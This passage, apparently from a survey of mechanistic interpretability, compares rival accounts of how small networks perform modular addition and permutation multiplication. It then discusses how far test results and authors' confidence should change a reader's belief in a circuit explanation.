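Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP on every pair of numbers and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but this did not explain how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, for constant-attention networks, also with p = 59.

They found that each neuron mostly uses one frequency, and that its input is a wave with some shift φᵢ, called its phase. The neuron's output weights also form a wave across the possible answers, and the phase of this second wave is almost exactly 2φᵢ. Leaving aside the pizza factor, which is the same for every neuron with that frequency, neuron i adds this amount to the score for c, multiplied by a weight of its own:

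$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi_i\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi_i)$$

The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with its phase and the input determining the height and its weights determining the width. The exact area is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

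This is the score the network needs, and no neuron has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb) to produce it. A few neurons are enough to approximate the exact area. When a + b and c are both 0, that area is 0.667, while eight neurons with evenly spaced phases would give 0.785 and sixteen would give 0.693. Yip and colleagues' main network has 512 neurons shared between four key frequencies.

Yip and colleagues tested the explanation with a bound that holds for every input, as in a compact proof. The curve's height can't change faster than a fixed rate, so a rectangle's maximum error depends on how far it extends from its neuron's phase. The resulting upper bound on the total error is 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. This is non-vacuous because it is below 100%, but the actual error is only 3% to 5%. Errors from rectangles that are too wide partly cancel errors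 from neighbours that are too narrow, and they had no efficient way to account for this. The bound covers only how well the MLP approximates the integral, not how often the network gives the right answer.

Yip and colleagues then checked 150 more networks trained from other random seeds. Of all 151, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Among those 100, the double-phase rule held closely at every key frequency in 78, and the phases were roughly evenly spaced in 54. The actual errors were below 10% for 82% of the combinations of network and frequency. The integration account therefore fits most of these networks reasonably well, but many are less regular than the main example.

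One result didn't fit the pizza. The main network has constant attention, yet the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits and the pizza formula only 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second wave in most neurons, with twice the main frequency. Doubling the frequency brings opposite numbers together. On the clock face, 10 and 4 both move to 240°. The second wave adds a term proportional to

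$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

For opposite numbers, the first cosine is −1, so the term raises the right answer's score where the pizza gives almost no signal. For numbers close together, the term lowers the score. Both effects make the right answer's score depend less on a − b, so the logits look more like a clock's.

Zhong and colleagues had found a term of this form in their constant-attention network, which they called an accompanying pizza, but concluded that it mattered little to the final predictions. Yip and colleagues' result makes the term much more important for interpreting the logits. In Nanda and colleagues' study, the clock formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits. We now know that the formula can fit even better in a network that averages its embeddings, so this measurement is about equally likely whether the network uses a clock or a pizza.

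### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks, pizzas and MLPs without attention all use an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, to find 8 + 6 mod 12, we can use the sum's remainders after division by 3 and by 4, which are both 2. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, 2, 5, 8 and 11 leave 2 after division by 3, while 2, 6 and 10 leave 2 after division by 4. Only 2 is in both groups, so it is the answer.

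This method needs a modulus with suitable factors, but 59 and 113 are prime. The approximate version therefore uses groups of numbers close together on a neuron's circle. With p = 11 and frequency 4, the order around the circle is 0, 3, 6, 9, 1, 4, 7, 10, 2, 5, 8. A wave that peaks at 0 is positive at 5, 8, 0, 3 and 6, each 3 more than the last mod 11. Many such groups, at several frequencies, include the right answer, so it gets the highest total score.

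McCracken and colleagues also calculated how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and adds up cos(w(a+b−c)) for each, so that the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, it beats every other answer by more than δm if

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

Five frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the maximum score when p is 59, and nine are enough when p is 5,900. In the trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, except in an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learns about p/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding an embedding or another layer reduces the number.

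They also replaced the input to each first-layer neuron with the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Networks with one to four layers kept their accuracy across a wide range of training settings, although later layers in transformers also needed waves in a + b. This is good evidence for the shared template, but the template gives only a rough number of frequencies. It does not specify which ones a network will learn, or exactly how the network will combine a and b. McCracken and colleagues accept that clocks and pizzas could be different implementations of their algorithm.

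In December 2025, several of the same researchers made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks also share an implementation. Their theorem is about what first-layer neurons receive before the ReLU. It assumes that each one is a "simple neuron", whose input is

$$N(a,b) = \cos(wa+\phi_L) + \cos(wb+\phi_R)$$

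It considers at least two such neurons with the same frequency, and assumes that the phases φ_L and φ_R have the same probability distribution and vary continuously. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the inputs to the whole group depend only on cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, and they fill a disc. If the phases differ in any neuron, the inputs depend on the sine and cosine of each number separately, which gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock's cos(w(a+b)) appears in neither case.

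The theorem predictably excludes the clock, because a simple neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, while cos(w(a+b)) contains products of such waves. The argument therefore depends mainly on how closely real neurons match the simple form.

To check this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues published. In each network, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to a group of neurons with the same frequency. In both, two components explained more than 99% of the variance and the points formed a disc. For comparison, an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side needed four components, each explaining about 25%, as expected for a torus.

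They then trained 703 networks of each type and recorded the pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most strongly. In transformers with either learned or constant attention, most of these pairs were close to a = b, so the neuron's two phases were nearly equal. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the two kinds of transformer differed by 0.02 to 0.03, and each differed from the side-by-side MLP by at least 0.17. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

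The evidence for the shared disc is convincing, but the paper's appendices give reasons to doubt the wider conclusion. Some first-layer neurons in the learned-attention networks also contain a wave in a + b, which the researchers attribute to attention acting as a weak non-linearity. Zhong and colleagues' two metrics still differ between the two kinds of transformer. The difference in gradient symmetricity was 0.78 on the same kind of scale, although neither metric sorts every network correctly.

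Zhong and colleagues' experiment with a single circle is harder to reconcile with a shared implementation. If the learned-attention network only averaged its embeddings, it should have failed on pairs of inputs at nearly opposite points on the circle, but its accuracy did not depend on a − b. Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance rather than by their effect on the answer, so a direction with under 1% of the variance could still matter. The neurons with a wave in a + b might explain the result. Removing that wave and repeating the experiment would test this.

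The component analysis also left out Nanda and colleagues' original network, which had a larger p and different training settings. In that network, two of the four attention heads approximately computed formulas with products of sines and cosines, which is closer to what the clock requires.

No one seems to have published a reply to the December 2025 paper yet. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still present trigonometric identities as the algorithm these networks learn.

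### What lasted and what changed

The use of a few frequencies and the final score based on cos(w(a+b−c)) have both held up well in networks with trainable embeddings. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in support of the circular arrangement and calls it a robust regularity, although Zhong and colleagues' many non-circular networks show that it isn't universal. Evidence from other networks also supports the relation between phases. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, which is the same as Yip and colleagues' double-phase rule when the input phases are equal.

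Nanda and colleagues' account of grokking is also largely unaffected, because their measurements depend on which frequencies the network uses, not on how it combines the two numbers.

The revision changed the explanation of the middle of the algorithm. For constant-attention networks, the explanation is now averaging followed by approximate integration, rather than multiplication through trigonometric identities. For learned-attention networks, the question is still open. The revision is consistent with the measurements of Nanda and colleagues, who showed that the MLP's output matched the result of a trigonometric identity, but not that the network carried out the identity's steps.

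Whether clock and pizza count as the same algorithm depends on how much detail we include. They compute the same function, both fit McCracken and colleagues' template, and they may pass nearly the same disc to the ReLU. But if removing all but one circle makes only one of the networks fail on nearly opposite pairs, we need a different account of each network to predict that result. Researchers who claim that two networks run the same algorithm should therefore specify which intermediate quantities must match and which interventions should affect both networks in the same way.

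## Permutation multiplication: three accounts of the same network

Later work discarded the middle step of the first explanation of modular addition but kept most of the rest. The explanations of networks that multiply permutations conflict more. In 2023 and 2024, three research groups studied the same task with the same kind of network. The second group rejected the algorithm the first had proposed, and the third found structure that both had missed.

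### The task and the network

A permutation rearranges a fixed number of objects. Five objects in five slots can be rearranged in 120 ways. Doing one rearrangement after another gives a rearrangement called their product. The network receives two permutations, x and y, and must output the product xy, which means applying y first and then x. The order matters. If we swap slots 1 and 2 and then slots 2 and 3, the object from slot 1 ends up in slot 3. If we do the swaps in the opposite order, it ends up in slot 2.

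There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of permutations, and all three teams trained their main networks on 40% of them. As in modular addition, the network memorises these pairs first and learns to multiply the others much later.

The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and no attention. Each neuron has one number for every possible x and another for every possible y. It adds the two numbers it gets, applies ReLU, and contributes the result to the score of each possible answer z:

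$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_{i} U_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[L_i(x) + R_i(y)\big]$$

Some versions also add a fixed bias to each score. Every neuron has three lists of 120 numbers, L, R and U, and a full explanation has to account for about 46,000 numbers.

### Subgroups, cosets and representations

A subgroup is a set of permutations in which combining any two members gives another member. For example, six of the 24 permutations of four objects leave the object in slot 4 where it is. Doing two of these in a row still leaves it there, so the six form a subgroup. The even permutations, which take an even number of swaps, form another.

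Combining every member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset. Six permutations leave the object in slot 4 in place. If we follow each of them with a swap of slots 1 and 4, we get the six that move that object to slot 1. There is one coset for each destination, so the cosets group all 24 permutations by where the object in slot 4 goes. If we apply the extra permutation first instead, the cosets group them by which object arrives in slot 4. The subgroup of even permutations has two cosets, the even permutations and the odd ones.

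A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. For three objects, the simplest way is to use matrices that rearrange a list of three numbers:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The two matrices before the equals sign act from right to left. The right one swaps the second and third numbers, then the left one swaps the first and second. Together they turn (p, q, r) into (r, p, q).

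These matrices don't change a list of three equal numbers. Separating out that unchanging part leaves a two-dimensional representation, in which the matrices rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle, rearranging its corners. This representation is called irreducible because it can't be split further. For five objects, the same step gives a four-dimensional irreducible representation called the standard representation. It is one of seven irreducible representations for five objects. The others include the trivial representation, which assigns 1 to every permutation, and the sign representation, which assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones.

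### The first account: multiplying matrices

In modular addition, each frequency corresponds to an irreducible representation made of rotations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used this connection to extend the trigonometric algorithm to permutations and other groups. They proposed that the network works in three steps:

1. It converts x and y into their matrices, ρ(x) and ρ(y).
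2. It multiplies these to get ρ(xy).
3. It scores each answer z by multiplying ρ(xy) by the matrix that undoes z and adding up the diagonal entries, a sum called the trace.

The trace is highest when z is the right answer. In the standard representation, it equals the number of objects that xy and z put in the same slot, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, an answer off by one swap scores 2, and one that puts every object in the wrong slot scores −1.

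Chughtai and colleagues gave four lines of evidence from one closely studied network. First, the scores matched the prediction. The traces from the sign and standard representations together explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and the other representations contributed nothing. When they replaced the scores with this approximation, the loss fell by 70%.

Their second line of evidence came from the weights. The lists L and R could have varied in up to 120 independent directions, but they varied in only 17, one for the sign representation and 16 for the entries of the standard representation's four-by-four matrices. The same 17 directions accounted for 94% of the output weights.

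Third, the hidden neurons divided cleanly into seven that used the sign representation, 119 that used the standard one, and two that never fired. The matrix entries for x, y and xy explained 88% of the variance in the standard neurons, although the entries for xy accounted for only 11%. Combining activations from many neurons recovered the matrix ρ(xy) almost exactly.

Finally, they ran ablations. Removing the directions that carry the standard matrix for xy raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from giving all 120 answers equal probability. Removing the directions for x and y alone made no difference.

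All four results fit the proposed algorithm, but much of this evidence has the weakness we saw in modular addition, because any network that gives the right answer must have information about xy in its hidden layer, and its scores must depend on that information, however it multiplies the permutations. Matrix multiplication is the step that distinguishes this algorithm, but a neuron can only add two numbers and apply ReLU.

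Chughtai and colleagues worked out this step for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. If s and t are the signs of x and y, then

$$|s+t| - |s-t| = 2st$$

and two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value. They expected the network to multiply larger matrices in a similar way, but they did not show how it does so. They also noticed that the embeddings formed clusters that matched the cosets of a subgroup. The clusters belonged to different subgroups in different networks, and the plotting method involved some randomness, so they found it hard to say whether this meant anything.

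They then studied seven groups with two architectures, training four networks for each combination, and concluded that every network used their algorithm. They wrote that they could "completely characterize" the circuits that networks learn on this task, but warned that studying one network is not enough. The network they had studied most closely used only two of the six non-trivial representations, and other networks trained the same way used different ones.

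### The second account: sorting permutations into cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated this experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. They found that each list of numbers a neuron receives before the ReLU contained only a few different values, and that permutations in the same coset had the same value.

The simplest case is a neuron that uses the even and odd permutations. Its number for x is 1 if x is even and −1 if x is odd, and its number for y is the reverse:

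| x | y | Sum | After ReLU | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

The product must be odd if the neuron fires, but it could be odd or even if the neuron doesn't, because ReLU turns −2 into 0. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires when the first neuron's ReLU receives −2, so the two neurons together determine whether the product is odd or even. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two sign neurons.

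Most neurons use larger families of cosets. Consider a neuron that tests whether the product moves the object in slot 5 to slot 1. The permutation y acts first and moves that object to some slot k. Then x has to take the object in slot k to slot 1. The neuron has a number for y that depends only on where y moves the object in slot 5, and a number for x that depends only on which slot supplies slot 1:

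| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for x, if x takes this slot to slot 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number for y, if y moves slot 5 to this slot | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The numbers sum to zero exactly when the two slots match, which happens in five of the 25 combinations. Ten combinations give a positive sum and make the neuron fire, and ten give a negative sum, which ReLU sets to zero. When the neuron fires, the product cannot move slot 5 to slot 1, and the output weights favour answers that don't. A partner neuron with the signs reversed covers the ten negative combinations. Together, neurons for all 25 pairs of starting and finishing slots can identify any permutation.

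To check how common these neurons are, Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. For each neuron, they added up the variance of its values within each coset and divided the total by the overall variance. The result is 0 if the neuron has one value per coset. They tried every subgroup, 156 for five objects and 1,455 for six, and kept the best match. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, most of them below one millionth. Luck can't explain matches this close, although it would produce some loose matches with so many subgroups to choose from.

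Their ablations are less convincing. When they removed every neuron that scored 1 or more, accuracy didn't change in 126 of the 128 five-object networks, and it fell only to 99% and 98% in the other two. But if more than 99.2% of neurons score below 1, this removes only about one neuron per network on average. A stricter threshold removed 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, and at least three quarters of the networks were still fully accurate. This is better evidence that the neurons that closely match cosets account for most of a network's accuracy, but it doesn't test how they compute the answer.

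To test the coset account, they changed the networks in ways whose effects it predicts. For example, they flipped the signs of the numbers for x, y or both. Flipping both should do no harm, because numbers that cancelled before still cancel, while flipping only one should ruin the network. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which should help because a single neuron could then detect every mismatch. All of the interventions had the predicted effects.

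### Evidence that fits both accounts

Stander and colleagues then re-examined the evidence for matrix multiplication and decided that most of it also fitted their account, including the match between the scores and the traces. The permutations that move slot 5 to slot 1 form a coset, and there is one such coset for each pair of slots. The number of these cosets that contain both xy and z is therefore the number of objects that the two permutations put in the same slot, which is the standard trace plus one. A network that counts shared cosets will produce scores that correlate with the trace, even if it never multiplies matrices.

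They also agreed that the weights concentrate on a few representations, but they attributed this to the cosets, because a list of numbers that is constant on cosets can involve only certain representations. They didn't repeat all the earlier ablations, but they ran their own and found that the weights involved in these patterns were essential to the network's performance.

They could not replicate two of the earlier findings. Apart from the sign representation, they found no evidence that the embeddings work as a lookup table of matrices or that the hidden layer multiplies matrices. Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as finding a matrix. Chughtai and colleagues could calculate the entries of ρ(xy) from the activations, but that does not mean the network calculates them as a step towards the answer.

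Stander and colleagues also listed results that they thought the matrix account didn't predict, including the concentration on cosets and the improvement with the absolute value. They say in their abstract that they "completely reverse engineer" the networks, but warn in their introduction that "it is incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions". The warning is about their field and their disagreement with Chughtai and colleagues, but it turned out to also apply to their own account.

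### Repeating the interventions where the account is false

Wu and colleagues, whose four-step verifier we have already discussed, asked whether a network that *doesn't* use cosets would react to the interventions in the same way. They trained networks to add numbers modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups are zero alone and the whole set of numbers. Sorting numbers by the cosets of either gives no useful information, because the cosets of zero are single numbers and the whole set is one big coset. The coset account therefore can't be true of these networks. They ran the same interventions 128 times and compared the average accuracy with the figures from Stander and colleagues:

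| Intervention | Permutation networks | Addition networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Flip the signs of only one | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 0 | 97.8% | 76.9% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

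Every intervention changed the result in the same direction in both columns. The noise has the same spread in each of the last three rows. Stander and colleagues expected noise with an average of 1 to do the most damage, because it makes neurons fire when their inputs should cancel, and that also happened in the addition networks.

Two of the results have simple explanations that don't involve cosets. Swapping the embeddings should damage any network that multiplies permutations, because the order matters. It even damages the addition networks, where the order doesn't matter, since their neurons have learned different numbers for the two inputs. The absolute value result, which looked like the most distinctive prediction, follows from a simple identity:

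$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}|s|$$

ReLU(s) equals ½s + ½|s|. In the circuit that Wu and colleagues propose, the ½s terms cancel in the sum over neurons, so only ½|s| affects the answer. Replacing ReLU with |s| therefore roughly doubles the scores. If a network is already right nearly every time, doubling its scores makes it more confident and lowers the loss. The loss fell in both kinds of network, from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³ for permutations and from 0.071 to 0.0045 for addition.

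This control greatly weakens the evidence from the interventions. The results come out the same way in networks for which the account is false, so their likelihood ratio is close to one when we compare cosets with an algorithm like the one for addition. Without the control, a reader might have thought that a wrong account would be unlikely to predict all of these results.

The control is on a different task, so it doesn't show which other algorithm a permutation network might use. The sizes of the effects also differ, especially for the noise, and Wu and colleagues trained their networks for fewer steps. But the coset account had predicted only the directions of the effects. Passing the intervention tests was weak evidence for the account, though failing them could have refuted it. If flipping both signs had ruined the permutation networks, for example, that would have counted strongly against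 the account.

The control also doesn't invalidate the measurements of the neurons. The permutation networks' neurons do have nearly constant values on cosets, but it remained uncertain whether this was enough to explain how the networks multiply.

### The structure both accounts had missed

Wu and colleagues argue that neither the coset account nor the matrix account explains enough. The coset account requires a neuron's two numbers to cancel when the slots match, but many sets of numbers do this, and some of them would work badly. Suppose the numbers for the first two slots were 4 and 3.9 instead of 4 and 2. The neuron would still be constant on cosets, but it would barely react when one slot was 1 and the other was 2. The coset account also leaves out the bias and how much lower the output weights are for answers inside the coset. The matrix account doesn't explain what the ReLUs do.

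Their own account starts with the matrices of a representation, but follows what these do to a small set of vectors. In the two-dimensional representation for three objects, the matrices rearrange the corners of a triangle. In the standard representation for five objects, they rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues found that the network learns such a set, which we can call B. It has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors b and b′ in the set, and all of these neurons share one further vector, a. Apart from a scale factor, the circuit is

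$$\text{score}(z) = -\sum_{b,\,b' \in B} \big(b\cdot\rho(z)b'\big)\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[b\cdot\rho(x)a - a\cdot\rho(y)b'\big]$$

We can think of each vector in B as a slot whose value is its dot product with a, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. For the pair of slots 1 and 5, the expression inside the ReLU is the value of the slot that x takes to slot 1, minus the value of the slot where y puts the object from slot 5. This is the coset neuron in the second table above.

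The new part is how the neurons fit together. All 25 use the same five slot numbers, and their output weights follow from the same vectors. In this example, the weight is −0.8 for answers that move slot 5 to slot 1 and 0.2 for all others.

Adding up the neurons gives each answer z a fixed score minus a penalty for each object. The penalty is the number of the slot from which x would have to collect the object for z to be right, minus the number of the slot where y put it, or 0 if the result is negative. For the right answer, the two slots are the same for every object, so there is no penalty. A wrong answer mixes up at least two slots, and as long as the five slot numbers are different, at least one of the differences is positive, so the wrong answer scores lower. Wu and colleagues prove that for this representation the right answer gets the highest score whichever vector a the network has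 learned.

This also shows where the matrix account goes wrong. Suppose one wrong answer swaps slots 1 and 2, and another swaps slots 1 and 5. Both put three of the five objects in the right place, so the trace gives them the same score. In the new circuit, their penalties are 4 − 2 = 2 and 4 − (−4) = 8. The trace only approximates these scores, which is compatible with the 15% of the variance that Chughtai and colleagues left unexplained.

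Both earlier groups were partly right. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's list of numbers has the form their circuit requires if and only if it is built from a single irreducible representation and is constant on cosets, the two properties the earlier groups had found. Neither group had found the shared vector a or the rule that connects the output weights to the inputs.

The new account also explained a puzzling result from the first study. Chughtai and colleagues had trained 50 networks and found that the networks learned the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one, although the researchers had expected the two to be equally complex. The smallest set of vectors has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 of the 128 available neurons for the first and at least 100 for the second. More generally,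 the larger a representation's smallest set, the less often the networks learned it.

### Bounds on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects and tried to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of each. In a network that followed their circuit exactly, the right answer would lead by the same margin on every pair of inputs, because the penalty for a wrong answer depends only on which slots it mixes up. A verifier can therefore find the margin by running the idealised network once, instead of once for each of the 14,400 input pairs. It then has to bound how far the real network differs from the idealised one.

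The coset account gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network. The new account gave an average bound of 50.4%, and its verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run the network on every pair. The time saved is modest and doesn't include the time taken to find the vectors for each network. More importantly, the verifier could skip most of the inputs and still guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks.

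The average combines very different results. About half of the networks had bounds near 100%, and most of the others had bounds of 0%, although all of them were almost perfectly accurate. When Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds, they found that many didn't follow the circuit. In some, the neurons did not all share the same vector a. These networks also had larger weights and a higher loss, so training had probably settled on an inferior solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral, but don't claim to understand them.

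Excluding both kinds leaves 55% of the networks, with an average bound of 91.7%. The exclusions aren't arbitrary, because researchers can check for either problem directly in the weights. But Wu and colleagues found the problems by investigating failures, so 50.4% is the fairer measure of how well the account would do on a new, unexamined network.

The failed bounds were useful because nothing else had shown that these networks differed from the others. The networks multiplied permutations correctly, and their neurons used single representations and were constant on cosets, just like those in the other networks. A researcher who checked only these two properties would have concluded that all 100 networks worked the same way. Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gaps in their understanding by trying and failing to prove bounds.

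The account has more direct support in the 55% of networks that fit it. When Wu and colleagues replaced all of these networks' weights with the idealised ones, the loss went down in every case. This suggests that the differences between the real and idealised weights were mostly noise.

The account fits fewer of the networks on other groups. It didn't fit 48% of the networks for permutations of four objects, or 78% of those for even permutations of five objects. Wu and colleagues report that the missing pairs are more common when the sets of vectors are large compared with the group, and permutations of five objects are a favourable case.

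The 0% bounds are much weaker evidence against the coset account than they may appear, because Wu and colleagues don't treat a vacuous bound as strong evidence against an explanation. Their verifier for this account averaged each neuron's numbers within cosets and used the worst case for everything the account doesn't specify. Because the account doesn't cover biases and a large one would have spoiled the bounds, they trained separate networks without a bias for this test, but they still got 0%. The bounds show that the coset account, as they translated it, specifies too little to guarantee a network's accuracy. Its description of the neurons could still be right, and Wu and colleagues found that it held in every network they examined.

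## How far one analysis and its authors' confidence should move a reader

A passed test should change a reader's mind less the more often wrong explanations pass it too. The interventions on permutation networks are weaker evidence for the explanation than they first seemed, since Wu and colleagues got the same results from networks for which it was false.

### From a test result to a probability

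The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader gives a newly published explanation a 30% chance of being right, and correct explanations pass a certain test 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 explanations like this one, 300 are right, and 270 of those pass. If wrong explanations pass 60% of the time, 420 of the other 700 pass as well. The chance that an explanation is right, given that it passed, is

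$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6} = \frac{270}{270 + 420} \approx 39\%$$

Passing raises the reader's estimate by only nine percentage points. If wrong explanations pass 5% of the time, 35 of the 700 pass. Correct explanations then make up 270 of the 305 that pass, and the estimate rises to 89%.

The next table repeats the calculation for readers who start out more sceptical or more trusting. Wrong explanations pass the easy test 60% of the time and the hard test 5% of the time.

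| Estimate before | After passing the easy test | After passing the hard test | After failing the easy test | After failing the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
| 30% | 39% | 89% | 10% | 4% |
| 60% | 69% | 96% | 27% | 14% |

Failing the easy test lowers the middle reader's confidence by 20 points, more than twice as much as passing raises it. An easy test is therefore still worth running, even though a pass is weak evidence.

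Papers seldom report how often a wrong explanation would pass their tests, so readers have to judge this from the controls. *What Would Falsify It?* shows how much the choice of control matters. In its experiments, language models read that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer, then gave their own answer and explained it. In one model, the study found a direction in the activations that predicted which option the expert had named. Editing the activations along this direction shifted the model's predictions during the explanation more than editing along a random direction of matching geometry did, with all three random seeds.

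Many papers would have reported only the comparison with a random direction. The study also fitted a direction in the same way after scrambling the labels that recorded which option the expert had named. This direction carried no information about the expert's choice, yet it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the test was much easier to pass than the random direction had made it look.

### Tests that share a weakness

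Most circuit papers report several tests, but multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if the tests are conditionally independent. The hard test has a ratio of 0.9/0.05, or 18. Two such tests, if independent, would have a combined ratio of 324 and raise a reader's confidence from 30% to over 99%.

This is valid only if a wrong explanation that passes one test is no more likely than other wrong explanations to pass the next. Tests on the same prompts and the same network rarely meet this condition. For example, the repeated name in the standard IOI sentences is always the giver's, so an explanation that confuses being repeated with being the giver will pass any test that depends only on its predictions for those sentences.

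Suppose 5% of wrong explanations match the right one in this way throughout a dataset. They will pass every test that relies on the dataset, so the combined likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20. A reader who started with 30% confidence in the explanation can therefore never get past 90%. The first hard test already raised that reader's confidence to 89%, so a hundred more on the same prompts would add about one point. A single test on sentences that separate the two properties could add much more.

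Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, part of an online framework for grading claims in the field, similarly distinguishes replication from convergence. Rerunning activation patching with different settings counts as replication. Separate lines of evidence count as convergent only if the methods behind them fail for different reasons. *Verdicts* calls induction heads the best candidate for convergence, because analyses of attention patterns, weights, training, ablations and other models all support the same account of them.

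The grading scheme gives its highest grade to claims that are fully characterised within a stated scope. Its example is modular addition, on the grounds that the algorithm explains every weight matrix. This is hard to reconcile with Yip and colleagues' finding that the original explanation left the MLP's central step unexplained. Even a cautious grading scheme can repeat an overconfident claim if its editors rely on the original authors' account of what they explained.

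### Why the authors' confidence adds little

We can treat the authors' confidence as one more test result. Suppose 95% of researchers who publish a correct explanation are confident in it, and so are 90% of those who publish a wrong one. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so the authors' confidence should raise a reader's probability that the explanation is correct from 30% to only 31%. These numbers are also invented, but there are good reasons to expect the two rates of confidence to be close.

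Researchers usually keep revising an explanation until it convinces them, and they rarely publish one that doesn't. By the time a paper appears, they are likely to be confident in it whether or not they are right.

Researchers also choose the task, the prompts and the metric. Suppose a team can choose between five independent metrics, each of which a wrong explanation passes 5% of the time. The chance that a wrong explanation passes at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the team reports only the best result, the likelihood ratio is about 4.4 instead of the apparent 18, and a reader who started at about 30% confidence should end up at 65% instead of 89%. The team may not have meant to mislead anyone, since there are often defensible reasons to prefer the metric that worked.

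*What Would Falsify It?* guards against this by fixing its decision rules before looking at the final test data and analysing those data only once. The paper argues that if researchers replace an estimator each time it fails, the eventual success of one isn't evidence.

Researchers also seldom build a serious rival to their own explanation, so they can't find out whether it would pass the same tests. The dispute over permutation networks shows that two competent teams can each be sure of a different answer, but that case is well known because the accounts conflicted, so we should be careful about generalising from it.

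The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide to whether an explanation is right. When an explanation is coherent, each new result seems to fit it, even if the explanation is wrong. Two older studies, neither of them a circuit analysis, measured how easily this feeling can mislead people.

### Patterns in a neuron and outlines of a bird

Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the sentences that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for BERT, an early language model from Google, using several collections of text. Neuron 221 seemed to represent a different concept in each of three collections. A researcher who had used only one of them would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

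They also measured how often people see a pattern at all. People found one in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, and only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. The low rate for randomly chosen sentences shows that people weren't just inventing patterns in the other sets. But they found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons, so a pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit with a single meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of possible English sentences that any one collection covers.

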